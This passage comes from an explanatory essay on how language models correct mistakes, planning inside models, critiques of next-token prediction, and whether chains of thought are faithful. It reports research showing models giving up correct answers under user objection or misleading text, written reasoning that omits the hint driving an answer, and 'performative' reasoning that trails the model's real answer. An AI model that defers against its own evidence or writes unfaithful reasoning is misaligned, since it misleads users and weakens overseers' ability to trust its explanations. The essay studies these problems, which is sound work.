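Rewarding the second answer wasn't enough to teach self-correction. The model can also earn that reward by making its first answer as good as possible and then leaving it alone, and in practice this is what it learned to do. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained it in two stages. They first rewarded good second answers while keeping the first answers close to those of the original model, so that there were still mistakes to correct. They then rewarded both answers and added a bonus for progress:

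bonus = α × (score of second answer − score of first answer)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If α is 2, the reward for the second attempt is 3 for correcting a mistake, 1 for keeping a right answer, and −2 for replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

Most of the improvement came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. It did this on 15.8% of all problems before the training and 1.4% afterwards. The share of problems where it corrected a mistake rose from 4.6% to 5.8%, although it also had fewer mistakes to correct. The researchers trained the model on only one round of correction, so these results don't show what would happen after a second or third objection.

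Using reinforcement learning to train a model to answer in one attempt can make it worse at trying again. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B this way and then asked it to try again after each wrong answer. On about 70% of the problems it got wrong five times in a row, it gave exactly the same answer every time.

Their explanation is that this training concentrates probability on a few answers. If a model ignored the earlier turns and gave the same wrong answer 93% of the time, it would give that answer five times in a row in about 70% of cases (0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70).

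Liu and colleagues then trained the model on whole conversations in which "try again" followed each wrong answer. The share of problems it solved within five turns rose from 79.7% to 88.5%. They also tried penalizing repeated answers, and the share of new answers rose from 80% to over 90%. So a model can learn to use the fact that an answer has failed, even when nobody explains why.

### Deference or a failed search?

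A model that defers changes its answer because the user disagrees, even when its own evidence still supports the answer. A model that fails to search can't find a better answer, so it repeats the old one or tries another wrong one. A count of changed answers doesn't distinguish between these two behaviors. When a model drops a right answer in FlipFlop, that suggests deference, but the model may also have been unsure of the answer. Kumaran and colleagues provide better evidence, because they measured the model's confidence and stated how reliable the adviser was.

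*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the effect of an objection from the effect of the information that usually comes with it. After the model answered, the user asked again, agreed, objected without offering an alternative, or supplied an answer. Several older open models almost never corrected a mistake unless the user supplied the right answer, though an objection alone could make them change an answer that was already right.

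Tran looked more closely at 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly twice.

| What happened next | Mistakes repaired |
|---|---|
| The user kept asking, up to the fifth turn | 2 of 81 |
| The user asked in a new chat | 0 of 81 |
| The user allowed the model not to answer | 0 of 81 |
| The user supplied the correct answer | 75% to 95%, depending on the wording |

The model still got every question wrong in a new chat, without the old answer or any pressure from the user, so deference can't explain these errors. When the model was allowed not to answer, it declined on 94% of these questions and on 62% of those it had consistently answered correctly. It may have had some sign that its answers were doubtful, but it declined so many questions it could answer that declining is a poor guide to which answers would be wrong.

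The models usually copied supplied answers word for word, so the success of those answers doesn't show that the models checked them. They also replaced many right answers with plausible wrong ones from the user. When Tran supplied a retrieved sentence instead, the models corrected 67% to 76% of persistent mistakes if the sentence contained the answer and at most 12% if it didn't. In some tests, models abandoned up to 70% of their right answers after being given sentences without the answer, so text that didn't express a user's opinion also swayed them easily.

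The type of question may explain why Tran's results seem to conflict with Lee's, where an objection alone led to many corrections. Lee's questions came with four options, which the model could work through in a long reply. Tran asked for short facts, and more thought may not help a model that can't recall a name. Liu and colleagues' model repeated its answer in 70% of failures, which also suggests a failed search, because a deferential model would at least have changed its answer.

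Lee also looked inside the models for a shared cause of correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones. Lee trained a classifier to predict, from a model's internal numbers, when the model would correct a wrong answer. With short replies, the same classifier helped predict when the model would abandon a right answer, but with long replies it didn't improve on predictions from the model's confidence alone. A general tendency to change answers therefore seems to matter most when replies are short.

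Both problems could occur in the conversation about the bridge. The model might give up 1931 because the user objected, then return to it because it fails to generate a third date. A researcher could test this by repeating the conversation and giving the model a list of possible dates. If the model then chose a new date after the second objection, it probably returned to 1931 in the original conversation because it failed to search for other dates.

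## Does training on next-token prediction limit what a model can do?

Better training might stop a chatbot from going back to 1931. But some critics think there is a limit to how much training can help, because these models learned to write by predicting text. One argument is that text alone can't teach a model what words mean. Another is that mistakes must pile up in any system that writes one token at a time.

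### The octopus and the parrot

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two English speakers on separate islands. It listens until it can predict their messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. This works for small talk. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never come across a stick or a bear. Bender and Koller concluded that a system can't learn meaning from words alone, because meaning connects words to something outside them.

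In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together by their probabilities. *AI and the man behind the curtain* quotes a similar view from Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote in The Atlantic in June 2025 that chatbots produce writing "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about the next word.

Ben Riley's *In defense of stochastic parrots* compares training to filling in a "statistical word ledger", which the model draws on whether the prompt is the start of the Gettysburg Address or "What is a splurge minus a gibbons?" Riley accepts that millions of people find the models useful, and that newer training methods have improved them in ways Riley would not have predicted, but maintains that they still take in language and put out language.

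The comparison to a ledger is weak because a record of word sequences would have no entry for most prompts. *Séb Krier needs to rethink* (2026) describes a test with a fairy tale in which Princess Aurora calms a dragon by singing. When asked to retell it about Prince Alfred, Claude 4.5 changed little besides the name and appearance. When asked for a similar story about "XP-708-DQ", it turned the princess into an android, the dragon into a rogue warship, and the song into a signal that repaired the warship's code, but the events still matched the original paragraph by paragraph. To do this, the model needed some representation of the parts of a story and of which parts belong together.

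Bender and Koller could accept all of that, since relations among words are still form. The retelling doesn't show that Claude knows what a dragon is. But a lack of understanding limits what a model can do only if it leads to failures. The octopus failed partly because it had read so little, and a model trained on thousands of accounts of bears and sticks can give useful advice about both, whether or not it understands them.

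### What prediction can teach

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* argues that a model trained on human writing could become smarter than the writers, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose doctors record cases of a new disease that they don't understand. A bat farmer arrives with a cough and later develops a fever, and the doctors only have to write this down. A model would predict the fever best if it had worked out how the disease develops.

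Training doesn't guarantee that the model will get that far. Learning that "cough" and "fever" often appear together also lowers the penalty, and it's much easier.

Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, compares training with learning in the brain as well as with evolution. Many neuroscientists think the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. If so, a child learns addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but still ends up able to add. Alexander also describes research on how Claude predicts line breaks. The model tracks its position in the line using curves in a six-dimensional space, which it rotates to make comparisons. The training task did not specify this method.

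This argument is a good reply to anyone who infers a model's mechanism from its training task, but it doesn't show that the mechanism works well on any other problem. The comparison with evolution can also support the opposing view, since evolution left people with backs suited to walking on four legs.

### Why one token at a time is enough in principle

Suppose a program should write "black cat" half the time and "white dog" half the time, but never "black dog". It can do this by choosing one word at a time. It first chooses "black" or "white" with probability 0.5 each, then writes "cat" with probability 1 after "black" and "dog" with probability 1 after "white".

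As Bachmann and Nagarajan noted, the same method works for any collection of texts. The probability of a first token is the total probability of all the texts that begin with it:

p(x₁) = Σ p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), summed over every possible continuation.

The probability of the second token given the first is p(x₁, x₂) / p(x₁), and so on. When these probabilities are multiplied together, everything cancels except the probability of the whole text. So writing one token at a time doesn't exclude any text.

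The difficulty is in calculating the probabilities. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, and if it has to give the smallest prime factor of a 600-digit number straight away, it can't get the first digit right without more or less solving the problem. A chain of thought helps because the model can write out its working first. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang et al., 2026) shows that generating text token by token can sometimes increase what a transformer can express.

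Training may fail to find a network that can do a task, even if one exists. In the star-graph puzzle, for instance, ordinary next-token training taught models a shortcut, although the same networks could learn the solution when trained differently.

### LeCun's argument from errors

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, puts the argument about accumulating errors into a formula. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

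P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes this formula and its condition, "assuming independence of errors", from LeCun's slides. If e is 0.01, a 500-token answer has a 0.7% chance of being correct.

The algebra is right. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that it also assumes that e is the same at every position and that the model never recovers from an error. Suppose instead that it repairs a share r of its errors. Only the others count, so the chance of success becomes (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ. With e still at 0.01:

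| Errors repaired | Success over 500 tokens | Success over 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 8% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |

Repair helps a lot, but in this version it only delays the decline. A model that repairs 99% of its errors is back to 0.7% at 50,000 tokens.

The decline stops if the model can return to an old mistake at any later point. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. Suppose the text goes off track with probability e at each token and comes back with probability s. In a long text, the two kinds of change balance out, so

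e × (chance of being on track) = s × (chance of being off track).

Because the two chances add up to 1, the chance of being on track is s / (e + s). If e is 0.01 and s is 0.05, this chance is 83%, whether the text has 500 tokens or 50,000. If s is 0.001 instead, the chance is 9%. If s is zero, the chance of staying on track keeps falling towards zero as the text gets longer, as in LeCun's formula.

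In a loop, s is close to zero. Chen and Wang found some established loops that the model had no chance of escaping under nucleus sampling. Loops are therefore examples of what LeCun describes, but they support a general limit only if models usually fail to repair their errors. How often they repair errors varies widely. In Tsui's tests, Qwen3-32B rarely recovered from errors in its own text unless reasoning mode was on, and it wrote one token at a time in both modes.

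Some versions of the argument assume that a model can't recover from an error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures the distance between the model's output and a reference text in a way that later tokens can never reduce. This measure suits a task like copying out a password, where every token must be right, but not a response that gives an area as 48 and then corrects it to 24, because the final answer is right even though the error stays in the text. A comment on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* likewise points out that the chance of a wrong answer can rise during a chain of thought and then fall.

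The assumption that every token is equally risky is also doubtful. Arbuzov and Dong (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, report that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, while the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. If each of those 5% to 10% had a 1% risk of error and the rest had none, a 500-token text would have 25 to 50 risky tokens and a 61% to 78% chance of containing no error.

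But dropping the assumption of independence can make things worse for the model. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that two models often got the last digit of an answer wrong when they wrote out the whole number, and did better when they received the correct earlier digits. So a mistake can make later mistakes more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for this effect, in which the risk at step t is

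q × (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

where q is the risk at the first step and c is the influence of earlier errors. If both are 0.01, the risk at step 100 is 2.7%. Nobody has fitted these numbers to real models, so the formula only illustrates how the decline could be faster than LeCun's.

LeCun would prefer a different design. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) explains one alternative, in which a network gives a single score to a whole output instead of committing to one token at a time. The drawback is that turning these scores into probabilities requires summing over every possible output. According to Brown University (2026), LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop systems that learn from video, audio and other data as well as text. LeCun may be right that such systems will work better, but the error formula doesn't show that they will.

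### Traces of the training task

The best evidence that next-token training still affects models comes from their mistakes. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter.

A shift cipher is one such task. It replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so decoding it takes the same steps whatever the message. The researchers encoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" and asked GPT-4 to decode it. With a shift of 13, which people often use online to hide spoilers, GPT-4 decoded it perfectly. With a shift of 12, it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

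They also compared ordinary sentences with scrambled ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" These are some of GPT-4's results:

| Task | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a 13-place shift | 51% (ordinary sentence) | 13% (scrambled words) |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% (ordinary sentence) | 53% (scrambled words) |
| Translating into Pig Latin | 42% (usual rules) | 23% (rare variant) |

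The explanation uses Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer given the coded message is proportional to

P(message | answer) × P(answer).

The first term measures how well the answer fits the code, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. Suppose a model decodes imperfectly and gives the correct but odd sentence a fit of 0.9 and a wrong but more ordinary sentence a fit of 0.1. If the wrong sentence is 20 times as common, the products are in the ratio 0.9 to 2, and the wrong sentence gets 69% of the probability. A model that decoded perfectly would give the wrong sentence a fit of zero, so it wouldn't matter how common that sentence was. The training task therefore has the most influence where the model's method is unreliable.

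McCoy and colleagues claimed that some cases are harder than others for these models, and said explicitly that they were not claiming models can't do them. People also do better at tasks they have practised, so doing better on common ciphers than on rare ones isn't peculiar to next-token prediction. The effect of the answer's probability is better evidence that next-token training matters, because the decoding steps don't depend on that probability.

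The same researchers later tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1 was much better at rare tasks than earlier models. In the initial tests it did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones, but a difference reappeared when the tasks were harder. For example, when every word began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. When it formed acronyms from the second letters of words instead of the first, its accuracy hardly changed, but it used far more tokens.

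The closest thing to a replication since then is *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025), which tested GPT-4o on encoding and decoding shift ciphers. The prompt was an ordinary request that didn't restrict the format of the reply.

| Text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real words | 82% | 40% | 34% |
| Nonsense words | 16% | 20% | 18% |

GPT-4o did better with a shift of 3, which is more common online than the other two, but only on real words. It may have memorised how familiar words look in that cipher. Nonsense words may also split into less familiar tokens, which could explain part of the gap between the rows.

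### Familiar puzzles and unfamiliar languages

More recent models show related traces in riddles. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

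| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In 90.8% of their mistakes on the altered riddles, they looked for a trick that wasn't there. The researchers also tested memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

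All nine models answered without a long chain of thought, which probably hurt them. But extended reasoning doesn't entirely remove the problem. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, found that reasoning models also failed on trivial versions of famous puzzles, even when they could solve differently worded problems that needed the same logic. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and found that prompts for structured thinking reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them. In these cases, the model seems to have a suitable method but to use a memorised answer instead because the wording is familiar.

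In a larger test, *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave models 80 problems to solve in deliberately awkward programming languages such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The best models solved every problem in Python or JavaScript, but at most about 11% in any of the rare languages. Python has 340 to over 60,000 times as many public projects as these languages, so a lack of training data is an obvious explanation. But the languages are also very hard to write in, and the study can't fully separate the two causes.

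The scores changed a lot when the models could run their code and keep working. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) found in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* that GPT-5.4 then solved 79 of the 80 problems in Brainfuck, mostly by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. When the researchers banned that method, GPT-5.4 solved 29, and Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 64 to 27.

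On one problem, Opus first wrote a short Brainfuck program directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code, and the much longer result passed every test. Nobody had told it to try this. Scores are still higher in familiar languages, but that advantage didn't set a fixed limit, because the model could turn an unfamiliar task into a familiar one.

### How reinforcement learning changes the target

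During pretraining, a model's average penalty is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that people who answer a certain trick question write the wrong answer, A, 60% of the time and the right answer, B, 40% of the time. The penalty is then lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding picks the most probable answer, so it outputs A.

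Reinforcement learning could give B a score of 1 and A a score of 0. The model's average score is then its probability of writing B, which is highest when it always writes B, regardless of what most people write. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes this as maximising a reward rather than only minimising prediction errors.

In one common method, the model writes several responses to the same problem, and the software scores each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, then compares each score with the average. If two of eight responses are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones are 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens in the correct responses more probable and the tokens in the others less probable, in proportion to those differences.

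Reinforcement learning matters for LeCun's argument because it trains the model on responses that contain its own mistakes. Defenders of the argument have said that teaching a model to correct its mistakes would take a huge collection of model errors with corrections, which nobody would write. Reinforcement learning doesn't need one. If a response goes wrong, recovers and ends with the right answer, training makes the recovery more probable in that situation. It also rewards the mistake, since the whole response gets one score, but responses that make the same mistake and don't recover score zero.

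Training on a score has its own problems. Claude's habit of writing 48 came from a wrong label at this stage. The score can also depend on more than the answer. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that reasoning models are rewarded for putting their working in the required format as well.

### Does later training only shift the predictions?

Kelsey Piper argues in The Argument that almost all the intelligent behaviour people see in chatbots comes from training after pretraining. Part of Piper's evidence is that a chatbot can write deliberately surprising text on request, which would be odd if it could only produce the most likely words. The reader who called models next-token predictors at every stage replied that later training only shifts the predictions, because nearly all the information is already in the base model.

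Some evidence supports the reader's view. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) studied the base model Olmo-3-7B when it begins a paragraph with "Okay" while solving a mathematics problem. The researchers looked for the texts that produced the most similar internal numbers in the model. At the word "Okay", all of the closest matches came from chains of thought, and 77% still did 255 tokens later, compared with about 60% for randomly chosen paragraphs. In ordinary web text, the effect of "Okay" soon faded. So a base model can already work in a way that resembles a reasoning model, and Piper probably gives later training too much credit. But similar internal numbers don't show that the base model reasons well.

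Later training does shift the model's predictions, as any change in its output must, but the shift can be large. Pretraining, too, only shifts the predictions of a network that starts out with random ones. In the earlier example of a 20-step solution, a 50% chance at each step meant about one success in a million attempts. If training raises that chance to 95%, the model will succeed 36% of the time. Kumar and colleagues saw a real change of this kind in Gemini 1.5 Flash. Before their training, the model made its answers worse by reviewing them, and afterwards it made them better.

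The reader's reply points to a practical limit. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only after the model has written one. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a developer can collect enough successes to train the model on. At once in a billion, every attempt in practice scores zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem unless the developer starts with easier ones or gives credit for partial progress.

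## Do models plan ahead while writing one token at a time?

A model that writes one token at a time could choose each word only when it gets there, or settle on a later word first and write towards it. Both methods can produce the same text, so researchers have looked inside models to see which they use. Rhyming verse is a good test because the last word of a line has to rhyme and the words before it have to lead up to it.

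Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that it had improvised, picking "rabbit" at the last moment because the word rhymes and goes with carrots. The attribution graph pointed to a plan instead:

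1. At the end of the first line, features for the sound of "grab it" were active.
2. At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, these activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".
3. During the second line, the "rabbit" features made "like" more probable by activating features for comparisons.
4. At the end of the line, they made "rabbit" itself more probable.

To test this, the researchers changed features in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude dropped the comparison and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". Changes at other tokens in the prompt did not affect the last word.

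They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line no longer rhymes, but it leads up to "green".

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some plans, or Claude may not always plan. They say that attribution graphs gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes.

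### Why changing a model is better evidence than reading it

Researchers can also look for plans by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a later word from the model's internal numbers. But a successful probe shows only that these numbers correlate with the later word, not that they cause the model to write it.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, although the task requires no planning. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the probe itself may also have learned to work out the later word from information that the model holds for some other reason.

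Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions for planning. A representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that suit it (backward planning). In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and later write "Austin" because of that. But it would probably have written "is" anyway, so this is forward planning without backward planning.

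*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that probes can sometimes read a coming rhyme from a model's internal numbers at a point where changing those numbers rarely changes the rhyme. In the largest models of three families, probes could read the rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced the numbers there with numbers from a poem that had a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts in Gemma-3-27B, although that figure comes from only five pairs of poems, and almost never in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models kept using the last word of the first line, and changing the numbers at that word did change the rhyme.

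### Counting the space left on a line

The line-break study that Scott Alexander cites found a shorter plan in a more ordinary task. Many texts have a fixed line width, so a model that predicts them well has to predict where each line ends. At a width of 40 characters, the first line of the Gettysburg Address is "Four score and seven years ago our", which uses 34 characters and leaves 6. The next word, "fathers", needs 8 including the space before it, so it goes on the next line.

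Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line. Claude receives tokens, not letters, so it must have learned how long each token is. It adds up the lengths to track its position in the line and gets the line width from earlier lines. From these it estimates how many characters are left and compares that with the length of the word it is about to write. If the word doesn't fit, Claude writes a line break.

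The researchers checked this by changing Claude's internal count of the characters in a line. At one point in a text, Claude was 42 characters into a line. When they replaced the internal numbers for that position with those for other positions, its decision about whether to break the line changed. Removing the count had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

This plan reaches only one word ahead, but Claude has to represent that word before writing something else, and whether the word fits depends on a calculation.

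### How common is planning?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used a simpler method called steering. To steer a poem from the rhyme "sick" to the rhyme "pain", they computed

change = 1.5 × (average numbers for "pain" lines − average numbers for "sick" lines)

and added the result at a single token near the end of the first line. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B would normally continue "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With steering, it favoured "enduring sun and rain".

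They also tested whether the second line led up to its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. In all 23 models, the new word fit the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. Steering also worked on answers to questions. When the researchers steered a model from "eye" to "heart", it became more likely to write "a" instead of "an" before it reached the noun. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal and occurs even in models with a billion parameters.

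*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports much less planning in Gemma-2-2B. Given the carrot line, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for "habit" had no effect until the last word, so the model had improvised. But it planned in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by the second item, which Python numbers as 1. It wrote a comma after the list's name because it was going to add an instruction containing that 1. When the researchers suppressed the features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test.

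In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin replaced everything a model had computed at the line break with values from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin takes this as a limit on where Lindsey and colleagues' result applies, not as a refutation.

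Hanna and Ameisen got mixed results from the Qwen3 family. They had models continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the correct continuation is "an accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", and only those with at least 14 billion parameters reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Some smaller models could work out the later word but still got the earlier one wrong, as in "there are 1 dog". Suppressing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, so the larger models were planning in this case. In couplets, steering the larger models toward a new rhyme produced it about 40% of the time, but the rest of the line didn't suit that rhyme any better than the original line had.

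Researchers disagree partly about what counts as a plan. Maar and colleagues count a line that leads up to a rhyme's sound, while Nainani and colleagues look for a representation of one particular word. Jacopin ran the replacement test only at the line break, where Maar and colleagues also found that steering had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place when they measured backward planning, so the model could still take the rhyme from there, which may have hidden some of the preparation. There is therefore fairly broad evidence that models prepare for a rhyme's sound, but the evidence that they choose a particular word in advance comes mainly from larger models.

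Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the carrot experiment on a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe its internal numbers in words, and another to turn such descriptions back into numbers. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese", converted the edited description back into numbers, and used the difference to steer Claude. It then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", though the steering worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd. The couplet had been public for almost a year when Opus 4.6 came out, so the model may have memorised it, but memorisation wouldn't explain why the edit led it to write lines ending in "mouse".

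Almost all of these plans cover a single line or less. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) reports that a model can write a sentence of a given length that ends in a given word, such as ten words ending in "telescope". The model almost always matched the requested length exactly below 11 words, and its median error at 24 words was under four. But the prompt supplies the ending, so the model doesn't have to choose it.

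Whole paragraphs are harder to plan. *ParaScopes* (2025) found that Llama 3.2 3B's representation of its next paragraph is comparable to looking 5 to 10 tokens ahead. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from word frequency.

### Is this still only word-guessing?

In the carrot poem, features for a word that Claude 3.5 Haiku hadn't written yet changed the words leading up to it. In the line-break study, the decision to break a line depends on a count. Neither is "word-guessing" if that means choosing each word just because it tends to follow the previous ones.

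A sceptic can reply that planning is a good way to predict text. People who write couplets often think of the rhyme first, so a model will predict their lines better if it works out the likely rhyme early. This is a reasonable account of why a model would learn to plan, and it means planning doesn't show that a model is more than an imitator. But a sceptic who gives this account can no longer claim that the imitation works one word at a time.

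Hanna and Ameisen note that pretraining may give models little reason to plan, because if a model fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway. They suggest that reinforcement learning creates more pressure to plan because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. They didn't test this, but Maar and colleagues found more planning in instruction-tuned models than in base models.

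Planning a line also falls well short of goal-directed behaviour. When the researchers blocked "rabbit", Claude still found another rhyme, which is a little like getting around an obstacle to reach a goal. But "habit" was already active at the line break, and Claude hadn't tried "rabbit" and failed. None of these experiments tested whether a model drops a plan that isn't working, which a model in a loop needs to do.

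### Is the chain of thought the real reasoning?

For anything longer than a line, a model can write its plan down in a chain of thought. Whether that text is the reasoning that produces the answer is a separate dispute. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people should stop treating the text as thought. They accept that writing it improves the answers, but they object that a reader can't assume it leads logically to the answer, even if it is full of phrases like "wait a minute".

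Their best evidence comes from mazes. They trained networks on mazes, each paired with its correct path and a record of how a standard search algorithm had found it. They then trained other networks with each maze's record replaced by one from a different maze. These networks were still good at solving new mazes, and accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. Fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models also answered questions better after training on incorrect working than on correct working.

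So working can improve a model's answers even when the steps don't mean what they appear to mean. But a network trained on swapped records is likely to learn to ignore their content. Large models learn mostly from text in which the working supports the answer, so they may use it differently.

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) divides this into three properties:

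- **Sufficient:** the working determines the answer.
- **Complete:** the working includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer.
- **Necessary:** changing the working changes the answer.

A common way to test whether a model's written reasoning is complete is to add a hint to the prompt. Suppose a multiple-choice question mentions that a professor prefers C, and the model switches from B to C. If its written reasoning supports C without mentioning the professor, the reasoning is incomplete. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), when reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning rely on a hint, their reasoning mentions it less than 20% of the time. But *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an evaluation of 12 open models in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training methods than on size.

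Researchers can test whether a model needs its written working by editing it. Suppose a model writes "17 × 3 = 51", then adds 4 and gets 55. If someone changes the 51 to 61 and the model answers 65, it was using the written number. If it still answers 55, it may have ignored the working or noticed the mistake. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the working short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. The answers depended on the working much more in some tasks than in others.

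Difficulty seems to explain much of this variation. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared how early a probe could read the final answer inside a model with how early another model could tell it from the text. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which needs graduate-level science. The table shows the difference between the rates at which the two methods became more accurate as the response went on. A value near zero means the answer became clear inside the model and in the text at about the same rate.

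| Model | Recall questions | Graduate science |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the recall questions, the probe could often identify the model's answer almost from the start, while the text continued as if there were no answer yet. The researchers call this performative reasoning. Stopping the model once the probe predicted the answer with high confidence saved up to 80% of the tokens on these questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. On the harder questions, the answer emerged gradually, so the written reasoning apparently contributed to it.

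This fits the main reply to the sceptics. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx showing that chains of thought tend to be faithful when the model needs them to reach the answer. A model can follow a hint without reasoning step by step, so hint tests may make chains of thought look less faithful than they are on hard problems.

DeepSeek had drawn attention to R1 writing "aha" in the middle of a solution. Kambhampati and colleagues object that the word doesn't indicate a sudden change inside the model, the way it would in a person. But Boppana and colleagues found that such moments, along with backtracking, occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe's reading of the answer also shifted a lot. Their results were less consistent on whether the shift came at the same step as the "aha".

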